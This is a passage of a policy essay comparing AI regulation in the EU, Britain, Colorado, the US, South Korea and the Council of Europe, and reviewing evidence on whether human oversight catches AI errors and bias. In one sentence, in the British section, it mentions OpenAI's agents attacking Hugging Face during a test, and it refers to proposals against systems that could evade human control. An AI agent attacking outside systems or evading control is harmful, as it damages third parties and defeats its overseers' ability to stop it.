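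Enforcement will be hard as well. If the recruiter agrees with the tool 98 times out of 100, the tool may be very good or she may be rubber-stamping. An inspector could tell which only by knowing whom the hospital should have invited, and for many hiring decisions nobody can establish that. Bauer similarly argues that authorities can see whether the hospital assigned and trained somebody but can't easily see whether she is still capable of overruling the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias, so that the duty changes as psychologists learn more.

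### The company assesses itself

The company must then carry out a conformity assessment under Article 43. This step puts two arguments into law by making compliance a condition of sale, as supporters of advance controls wanted, and giving buyers a visible reason to trust the tool.

A company that develops a hiring tool does its own assessment. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the tool as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. The Act's listed uses also include credit scoring, education and access to benefits. Among all the listed uses, outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems, as the European Parliament and Council confirm. AI inside products such as medical devices follows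 the assessment rules for those products, which often involve an outside assessor.

The legislators said the law should limit the role of professional certifiers, at least in an initial phase, because their experience was in product safety, where the risks are different. That was a fair description of the market in 2024, but the limit leaves most high-risk systems with the self-assessment that Belfield and colleagues warned against. Regulators can demand the file afterwards and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain the file, though the Omnibus makes them request it through the authority that supervises the market.

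Article 43 also requires a new assessment when software is substantially modified. If a tool keeps learning after sale, however, the company can describe planned changes in its first assessment, and these will not count as substantial modifications. A company that describes monthly retraining on new CVs could therefore retrain every month under one assessment, as long as the changes stay within that description.

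### What the hospital has to do

Under Article 26 the hospital must appoint competent overseers, support them, and follow the instructions for use. It must monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk. These duties reflect the argument about accountability because they make the hospital responsible for the recruiter's working conditions, which makes it harder to blame her for a job that nobody could have done well.

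The hospital must also inform its staff before using the tool at work, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. This gives applicants a reason to ask questions, but they still won't know that the tool recommended 22% of men and 16% of women.

Article 27 also requires deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first use, as rights bodies had demanded. Deployers must describe who may be affected, how those people could be harmed, how humans will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of any data protection assessment they have already written, and the EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, is to supply a questionnaire.

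This duty applies only to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital must assess its hiring tool, but a supermarket chain that uses the same tool on 100,000 applicants need not. The argument from scale would suggest the opposite. Legislators were probably thinking of the state's special duty to respect rights, which matters less to an applicant who needs a job.

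### Trust in other digital laws

The Commission's belief that people use what they trust also influenced laws that are not mainly about AI. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, national regulators can award the title of "trusted flagger" to an organisation that shows it is expert at finding illegal content online, independent of the platforms, and careful. Platforms must deal with trusted flaggers' reports first. A trusted flagger must publish yearly reports, and the regulator can withdraw the title if its work deteriorates.

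The Data Governance Act, from the same year, covers intermediaries that connect people or companies holding data with others who want to use it. Many firms hesitate to share data with an intermediary that might exploit it. The law therefore bars intermediaries from using the data for their own purposes and requires them to run the service through a separate legal entity. An intermediary may display an EU label if a national authority confirms that it complies.

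Both laws allow the word "trusted" or an official label only under conditions that somebody else checks. This is closer to Laux's institutionalised distrust than the hiring tool's CE mark, which is based on its maker's own assessment.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The hospital does not have to do any of this yet. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The European Commission proposed this regulation in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026.

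| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI within regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reason for the delay is that the supporting work was late. European standards organisations are writing harmonised standards, and a company that follows them can presume it complies with the Act. Without them, each company must work out for itself what "effectively overseen" requires, and may pay to redo the work once a standard appears. Several member states had also failed to set up the authorities that would supervise compliance. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the old date would raise costs too much.

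This is a good reason to delay the company's self-assessment, which is worth little without a standard to measure against. But the postponement also covers the hospital's duties under Articles 26 and 27, where the same reason is weak, because a hospital needs no European standard to choose a trained recruiter, give her enough time, or tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The Commission had wanted the rules' start date to depend on when the standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible. Legislators fixed the dates instead, which gives companies more certainty, but the rules could again take effect before the standards are ready.

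The Commission proposed relaxing the test for using sensitive data to counter bias from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the European Union's negotiators restored the stricter wording. The difference matters when a company could find most of a bias using anonymised data, but could find it faster using applicants' real ethnic origin. The extra speed might make the real data necessary, but is unlikely to make them strictly necessary. Providers can already use sensitive data under this permission, so they can test for bias before the main duties begin.

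Other changes loosen the rules slightly. The Act used to require organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Organisations must now support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent, so the change matters more for other staff. The Commission will also publish a voluntary template for monitoring plans instead of a binding one. The Omnibus tightens the rules elsewhere by banning AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

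### Systems that reach the market first

The most serious objection to the delay, which Soares reported, is that systems sold in the meantime may never be subject to the Act. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave hiring software as an example.

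Under the Omnibus, this exemption depends on when the company first supplied that type and model, so it also covers copies sold later. If the company sells its hiring tool to one hospital on 1 December 2027, it may sell the unchanged tool to 499 more customers over the next ten years without a conformity assessment for any of them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but systems for private employers have no such deadline.

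Legislators had a reason to exempt earlier systems, since a company that sold a lawful product could not have designed it for rules that did not yet apply, and its customers may depend on it. This is a fair argument for copies already in use, but a much weaker one for copies sold years after the rules begin, when the company has had plenty of time to adapt. The Omnibus says the exemption should give providers sufficient time and make the rules clearer, but a time limit for private systems would have achieved both.

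Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the timetable encourages companies to release their riskiest systems early, because those carry the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, also warned of a race to market. His organisation and another campaign group counted the Commission's meetings in 2025 and found that 69% were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. The figures show who had access to officials, but they don't disprove the Commission's point that the standards were late.

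How many systems stay exempt will depend on what regulators treat as a significant change. A company that replaces the language model in its hiring tool every few months will probably lose the exemption soon, while one that uses a simple scoring formula could keep it for a decade by leaving the formula unchanged. The exemption therefore gives companies a reason to keep an old design, even when a change would make it fairer. If a company discovered in 2029 that its tool penalized career breaks, removing the penalty might count as a significant change and make the whole Act apply to the tool.

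An applicant whom an exempt tool rejects in 2029 will still be able to rely on the GDPR and discrimination law. But the AI Act will not have required the employer to appoint a competent overseer, or the company that built the tool to examine its data for bias. If she complains to an equality body, it may find there is no technical file to request.

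## How other countries have used them

A British company that launches hiring software in France in 2028 will first have to show that it meets the EU AI Act, but under current British law it could launch the same software at home without anyone's approval. Other countries have used the same arguments as the EU, but each tends to rely most on one, and that choice largely determines whom its rules protect and when.

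### Britain's looser rule on automated decisions

When Britain left the EU, it kept the GDPR, including its restriction on fully automated decisions. Parliament loosened that restriction in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from 5 February 2026. A British bank used to need a contract, a law or the applicant's explicit consent before it could let software alone refuse an applicant. It can now usually rely on its own legitimate interests, unless the applicant's interests outweigh them. Stricter conditions still apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

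The bank must still tell the applicant about the decision and let her respond. If she asks, it must also provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Britain has therefore kept the right to be heard but given up much of the restriction on making automated decisions in the first place. This is worst for people who never reply to official letters, like most of those in the Robodebt pilot.

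The British wording is stricter than the EU's in one respect. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a bank can't avoid the rules by having a clerk sign off on automated refusals without reviewing them. But someone still has to check whether the clerk actually reviews them, and the Act leaves ministers to define "meaningful" more precisely.

### A parliamentary case for prior approval

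The Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026), drawn from both Houses of Parliament, thinks British law leaves people poorly protected from AI. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* presents the results of its inquiry, which began in July 2025 and heard from regulators, companies, campaigners and the minister for AI. Like the European Commission, the committee worried that AI can cause harm very quickly and on a huge scale. Its examples included software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

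The committee also objected that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. If a shop with 20 employees buys hiring software that marks women down for career breaks, a rejected applicant can bring a discrimination claim against the shop, even though the shop never saw the training data and can't change the model. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent the harm, which here is mostly the software company.

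British regulators can't make that company prove anything before it sells the software. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. At a hearing on 4 February, recorded in the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti asked whether any of the three regulators present could give or refuse prior approval to an AI product. The data protection regulator replied that organisations must consult it about some high-risk processing, but that it has no veto.

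The committee therefore recommends an AI Bill that would require approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights before anyone could supply or use them. A new regulator would run the tests and could block a system or order its withdrawal. It could also order remedies for individuals without exposing them to prohibitive costs, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. For hiring software, this would be much stricter than the EU's approach, which lets the company assess its own software.

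The committee saw the same weakness in human oversight as Wagner and Laux. It thinks a "human in the loop" is not enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the result, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). Independence is a separate requirement because a benefits officer with the whole file and time to read it may still hesitate to overrule software that her manager chose and has publicly praised. The committee wants ministers to use their powers under data protection law to make clear that reviewers need both information and independence, and to ensure that people get enough information to challenge a decision.

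It would also ban some uses of AI outright, including subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions. Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* that the ban would also cover developing very powerful systems that risk causing widespread harm and could evade human control. This last proposal needs far more detail, because there is no agreed test for recognising such a system and a ban on development would have to apply before there was a finished model to examine.

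### Electricity or medicine

Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which can do enormous good or harm and have their own regulator in every developed country. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, replied that if AI is more like electricity, a general-purpose technology, the state would normally leave each sector's regulator to deal with its effects there. A new coordinating body could then pass questions to whichever regulator had the expertise.

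The law firm Brabners shares some of that concern. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) warn in *AI & Human Rights* that a single regulator may lack the specialist knowledge to judge AI in fields as different as healthcare and legal services. They also raise the problem of software that keeps changing after its release.

These are good reasons to let a health regulator judge diagnostic software, but weaker reasons to have no prior approval at all, since Parliament could give existing regulators the power of approval. That would leave a gap wherever no regulator is clearly responsible. Breeze said that some chatbots and image generators had turned out to be at the edge of Ofcom's remit or outside it.

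### Powers and money

The regulators disagreed about what they lacked. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said a lack of capacity and resources was one of its biggest problems. Its budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35% cut over ten years, while it has taken on extra duties. When Chakrabarti asked about a new AI regulator, Stephenson said the government should first fund the existing regulators properly.

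The other two regulators did not treat money as the main difficulty. Breeze said Ofcom's biggest challenge was the pace of change, but that it had the resources to cope, with about 60 experts in AI and machine learning. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said his office could always use more money but already had sufficient legal powers to intervene. The 2025 Act adds powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses. The evidence that funding matters more than powers therefore comes mainly from the equality regulator. Malcolm was also speaking about data protection, and a system can handle personal data lawfully while still treating one group worse than another.

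Stephenson gave an example of harm in a field with less regulation. The tax authority had used AI to look for people who kept claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases it flagged, people had not left permanently. Some had come home across the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland, and others had never taken their flight. If staff had checked 100 typical cases by hand before launch, they would have expected to find about 63 mistakes. The check would have taken little work, and a rule could have required it without a new regulator.

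Requiring prior approval across the whole economy would be far more burdensome. Suppose a regulator has 20 examiners and each application takes one of them two months, so they can decide 120 applications a year. If companies submit 300 in a year, 180 will be left at the end of it, and a company that applies then will wait 18 months before anyone starts on its file. The test Parliament meant to require would in practice be a long ban, with the harms of delay that critics of advance rules describe. The examiners could clear the queue by rubber-stamping applications, but then the systems would go unexamined.

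### The government's response

The government missed its deadline of 14 November 2026 to reply to the committee. On 1 December, Open Rights Group published *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which ten campaigners and academics complained to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for legislation, had promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill to create them.

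Burnham did speak about human control on 30 November, though for a different reason. He told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that people must always keep control of it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails he wants other countries to accept. One is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Burnham hopes the G20 group of large economies will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

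Such an agreement could succeed completely and still not help the family that wrongly lost its child benefit. Burnham wants people to be able to stop a very capable system, whereas the human rights committee also wants an official who can reconsider an individual decision. British spending reflects the first concern more than the second. According to the Associated Press, the American equivalent of the AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about $10 million, an eighth of the British institute's. That would put the British budget at about $80 million a year, several times the equality regulator's entire budget.

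A second parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) that AI can't spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. It calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator able to pause risky training and tests or delay a system's release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The proposed rules would apply during development, so they could have covered the test from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

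Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the AI Security Institute would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the ministers' decisions. Laux and colleagues complain that the company selling a system decides how much risk other people should bear. Giving that decision to ministers partly answers the complaint, because voters can remove a minister. But a minister who wants economic growth has a reason to accept too much risk.

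### Colorado changes its aim

The US Congress has not passed a general law on high-risk AI. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that bills to create safeguards failed despite support from both parties. States have acted instead, and Colorado went furthest against discrimination.

Colorado's 2024 law covered AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination, including unlawful unequal effects that nobody intended. Most deployers would also have had to assess a system's impact every year. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but objected that it regulated results regardless of intent. In December 2025 President Donald Trump criticised it in an executive order, arguing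 that it might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

That objection has some merit. As Chouldechova showed, forcing one measure of fairness to be equal across groups can make another unequal, and a lender could respond by distorting its risk estimates. But Colorado had required reasonable care, which a lender could have shown by looking for a less discriminatory model that was just as accurate.

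The law was due to start in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June and then, in May, replaced it with a narrower one that applies from 1 January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when automated technology plays a significant part in an important decision, and explain an unfavourable result. People will be able to correct false data and ask for human review. The new law drops the duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and the yearly impact assessments.

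Colorado's new law keeps the idea that people should get a hearing, but largely abandons the idea that AI should be tested for bias. It would help someone like Catherine Taylor. It does much less for an applicant whose postcode counts against her, who has to rely on ordinary discrimination law.

### Rules for agencies and promises from companies

The federal government has set stricter conditions for its own agencies than for private companies. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its likely effects, including on civil rights. The term covers AI that is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must also monitor these systems, train the people who oversee them and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and were to stop using any system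 that didn't.

The memorandum's title includes "public trust" as an aim, alongside innovation. It replaced a 2024 version from the Biden administration, which explicitly directed agencies to look for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it. Agencies can exempt small pilots, and a senior official can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work. These exceptions are sensible if officials use them rarely, but the agency that wants the system also grants the waiver.

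The government has relied on promises from the leading AI companies. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

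Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, the auditors can gather evidence but can't judge whether a company meets the standards. A company can also put pressure on an auditor it pays, a problem Laux and colleagues saw with Europe's notified bodies. The accord may still produce useful information sooner than a law could, since Congress would need much longer than three months to pass one. But a company that withdrew would break only a promise, not a law, and Trump wrote in September that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed.

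Australia plans to make similar duties compulsory. On 10 November its government announced that companies developing the most advanced AI would have to admit independent evaluators and report incidents promptly, and that a new regulator would enforce these duties. A parliamentary committee has since proposed giving evaluators "employee-like access" to the companies, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). None of this is law yet, and rules for advanced AI would not have covered Robodebt.

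### South Korea puts trust in the title

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its full title mentions both developing AI and establishing trust, and much of the Act promotes the industry through research, data centres and support for small companies. It therefore treats safeguards and growth as parts of the same project, as the European Commission's White Paper did.

The safeguards mainly concern "high-impact" AI, in fields such as healthcare, hiring and loan assessment. A company that provides such a system must tell users about it in advance, manage its risks, arrange human supervision and keep records of these measures. It must also be able to explain the system's results as far as is technically possible. Companies must label the output of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. However, companies only have to try to assess a high-impact system's effects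 on basic rights beforehand. The Act doesn't ban any uses of AI.

Minbyun, an association of Korean human rights lawyers, objected that the "users" the Act protects are often the hospitals and banks that buy AI, while the patients and borrowers affected by it get little protection. The association also saw a loophole in exemptions for systems with human involvement, a kind of exemption the European Commission rejects.

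South Korea's maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. This gives companies time to learn the rules, but a bank could save more than $20,000 by ignoring them. Customers may trust the bank more because the law exists, even though the bank has little financial reason to follow it.

### A treaty based on human rights

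The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It is the first legally binding treaty on AI. Governments that join must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, they must require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. They must also consider whether to ban some uses.

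The treaty gives governments much freedom in how they meet these obligations, though they can't do so by showing that people trust AI or use it more. The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the treaty's obligations or address the risks in another suitable way. A country could therefore impose strict tests on a welfare agency's software and much looser rules on a bank's.

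The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Breeze told the British committee in February 2026 that, as far as he knew, no signatory had yet ratified it. Britain has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and the committee wants a timetable for ratification and an AI Bill to implement it. Ratification alone would change little, since Malcolm expected it to leave his office's powers much as they are, and Stephenson understood the treaty as bringing together existing standards.

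| Jurisdiction and measure | Main reason | When control applies | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A hearing for the person affected | Mostly after the decision | Yes |
| UK: human rights committee's proposal | Human rights, including equality | Before supply or use | No |
| Colorado: 2026 replacement law | Explanation, correction and review | Notice before, other rights after | From 1 January 2027 |
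| US: rules for federal agencies | Public trust and protection of rights | Before and during use | Agencies only |
| US: White House accord | Safety at leading AI companies | Through continuing controls and audits | No |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Trust, as a support for growth | Before and during use | Yes, with a grace period for fines |
| Council of Europe: Framework Convention | Human rights | Throughout a system's life | Only states that ratify it, once it is in force |

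## Does human oversight catch errors and discrimination?

European, British, South Korean and American rules all rely on people to catch mistakes that testing misses, but lawmakers have rarely cited evidence that people can do this. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed the research and concluded that most of it suggests they can't.

### Green's case against oversight policies

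Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents on human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Restrictions on fully automated decisions don't cover systems that only advise officials, and officials who have discretion often use it badly. London police who checked a face recognition system's matches thought the matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrule a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

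The documents that call for meaningful oversight say officials should have the authority to overrule a system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant facts themselves. Judges already have this authority, and explaining a system can increase people's trust in it even when it is faulty. In studies that Green cites, people still relied too much on automation after training and explicit instructions to check it.

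Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes a poor system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence of a man named Loomis because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But judges have no reason to consult a score that can't change any sentence, and if it can, the court needed to decide whether COMPAS was good enough. It relied on the judge's discretion instead.

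This evidence is a strong reason not to assume that oversight works, but weaker evidence that it can't. Not every override is a mistake, since a judge who detains someone the software would release may know of a threat to a witness. Green also acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

He would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency, which would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. The agency could mostly automate a decision that needs little discretion if the algorithm is trustworthy. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. They should also decide alone in the mixed cases, unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

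Those tests would start with members of the public, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and continue with the officials who would use the system. The agency would then publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council agrees. Green's proposal would extend testing before launch from the software to the people who oversee it. He found no existing policy that required testing the two together.

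### When overruling a system adds errors

As in the earlier example of 10,000 refused applications, the errors left after review are those the overseer misses plus the correct decisions she reverses. For a system that answers yes or no, their share of all decisions is

final error = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

where

- e is the share of the system's answers that are wrong.
- h is the chance that the overseer overturns a wrong answer.
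- f is the chance that she overturns a right one.

The table shows what happens if she overturns half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. The last column gives the highest f at which she could break even if she still caught half of the errors.

| System's error rate | Error rate after review | Highest f that adds no errors overall |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18.5% | 21.4% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.6% |
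| 5% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

An overseer who greatly improves an inaccurate system can seriously worsen an accurate one. If e is the system's error rate, she reduces errors only if she is more than (1 − e)/e times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. That threshold is nine times for a system with a 10% error rate and 99 times for one with a 1% error rate. If she overturns 5% of right answers, she would make the system with a 1% error rate worse even if she caught every error.

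Agencies often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct it. In 2019 Green and Yiling Chen published experiments in which members of the public predicted risks with an algorithm's help. The algorithm's advice could make predictions more accurate, but participants were poor at judging when it was wrong, and they were usually wrong when they departed from it. They also used the advice in racially biased ways.

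The formula treats the overseer's behaviour as fixed, but people may oversee a system less well as it improves. Bauer argues that the ability to oversee a system decays when the system is good, presumably because people get little practice at finding faults. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, cite research on recruiters who seemed to fall "asleep at the wheel". The more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was better.

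The formula also counts all errors equally. If missing a brain bleed does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, a radiologist who finds one missed bleed and raises ten false alarms does more good than harm, even though she adds nine errors overall.

An overseer can also introduce discrimination into a fair system. Suppose a model correctly approves 1,000 creditworthy people from each of two groups, and a loan officer overturns 2% of the approvals in one group and 6% in the other. She wrongly refuses 20 people from the first group and 60 from the second.

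### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals stop an AI from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 other people act as applicants. They measured the applicants' work by how many sets of four numbers each could add up in five minutes. To measure whether applicants would repay a loan, the researchers lent them money that tripled in value and let them choose how much to give back. They then trained AI models to predict the results from what they knew about each person. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair"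 models left out both.

Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third saw a fair model's grades, a third saw a generic model's, and the rest had no AI. Everyone saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if the people they chose had done well. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

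The warning made no measurable difference, because the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. But they didn't follow either very often, although most would have earned significantly more if they had always done so. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's own summary, mentions only that people were equally likely to follow both kinds of AI, which could give the impression that they usually followed its suggestions.

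Overruling an AI this often can make decisions much less accurate. Suppose an AI picks the better applicant in 80% of pairs. A recruiter who overturns 45% of its choices, regardless of whether they are right, ends up with the better applicant only 53% of the time, slightly more often than if she tossed a coin.

The AI's advice changed who the professionals chose, even though they followed it so loosely. Without AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians when applicants were otherwise similar. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, they favoured men, and Italians were still at a disadvantage. The professionals' own stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one. The study therefore does not support the fear that a fair AI would help prejudiced people discriminate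 more precisely.

This is good evidence that a warning and the power to overrule the AI don't stop discrimination by themselves. It is weaker evidence about real personnel departments, where recruiters understand the jobs they are filling and can interview candidates. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals complained that they never learned whether their choices had turned out well, and they wanted better guidance on when to overrule the AI. They also saw themselves as representatives of their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, so an employer's instructions may matter more than a recruiter's sense of fairness.

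### A Danish job portal

Human review narrowed a gender gap at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first suggested 100 candidates for each vacancy, but recruiters can ignore the list. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

They compared a woman's chance of selection with a man's, among everyone whose CV was available online. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and 0.7 means a woman had 70% of a man's chance.

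| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top suggestions) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list first | 0.854 |
| – people they contacted from the list | 0.791 |
| – people they found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

The most convincing comparison is within the vacancies where recruiters looked at the list. There, the AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710, and the people recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791, so recruiters removed some but not all of the AI's bias.

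Kaya and Bogers also conclude that people and AI together produce fairer lists than people alone, but this is less certain. Recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The AI's ratio was 0.710 where they used its list and 0.699 overall, which implies a ratio of about 0.68 where they didn't. A balanced list may have been harder to produce for those vacancies, which could account for much of the small difference between 0.813 and 0.854.

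The Danish recruiters may have done better than the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender. They could also search the whole database and find people the AI had left out, which recruiters who see only a tool's recommendations can't do. Time probably helped too, since women's relative chances rose between the stage when recruiters viewed candidates and the stage when they opened CVs, and rose again when they contacted people.

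Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the results. Kaya and Bogers suggest this may be because the recruiters all use the same search software. If so, an employer might gain more by changing what all its recruiters see than by looking for unusually fair-minded ones.

The overall ratio also hides large gaps in both directions. In telecommunications, women had 37% of men's chance of contact, while in hairdressing and personal care they had more than three times men's chance. An employer could move its average closer to 1 by adding women in hairdressing, without helping women who want to work in telecommunications. A reviewer therefore needs figures for each kind of job.

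### Doctors who check AI diagnoses

Studies of AI that helps clinicians make decisions have had mixed results. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) write in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* that the reasons are not always clear. This may be partly because such a tool can improve a doctor's overall accuracy while causing her to make some mistakes she would otherwise have avoided.

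Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians to look for torn ligaments in MRI scans of 200 knees, with and without AI. The AI improved their diagnoses, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes they made while using it. The bias affected clinicians at every level of expertise.

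The 45.5% is a share of the mistakes made with AI, which are fewer than those made without it. Suppose a clinic makes 100 mistakes without AI and 40 with it, and automation bias causes 18 of the 40. The clinic makes 60 fewer mistakes with AI, but 18 patients still get a wrong diagnosis because the person checking the software accepted its wrong answer.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a more troubling experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, on a standard scale after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

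| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the override formula is applied to these figures, h is the second column and f is 100% minus the first column. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the last 40 cases. The formula gives an error rate after review of about 29% for the very experienced radiologists and 38% for the inexperienced ones. If the suggestions had been wrong only 5% of the time and the very experienced radiologists had behaved the same way, they would have raised the error rate to about 20%.

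That is a rough estimate, because radiologists might trust a better system more and overturn fewer of its correct ratings. The suggestions in the experiment also didn't come from a real product, and they were probably wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. Experience helped, but more than half of the wrong suggestions still misled the best group.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled over a hundred studies from many fields. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. By that comparison, teams did worse on tasks that required a decision and better on tasks that required creating something. They also tended to do worse when the AI alone outperformed the person, and better when it didn't.

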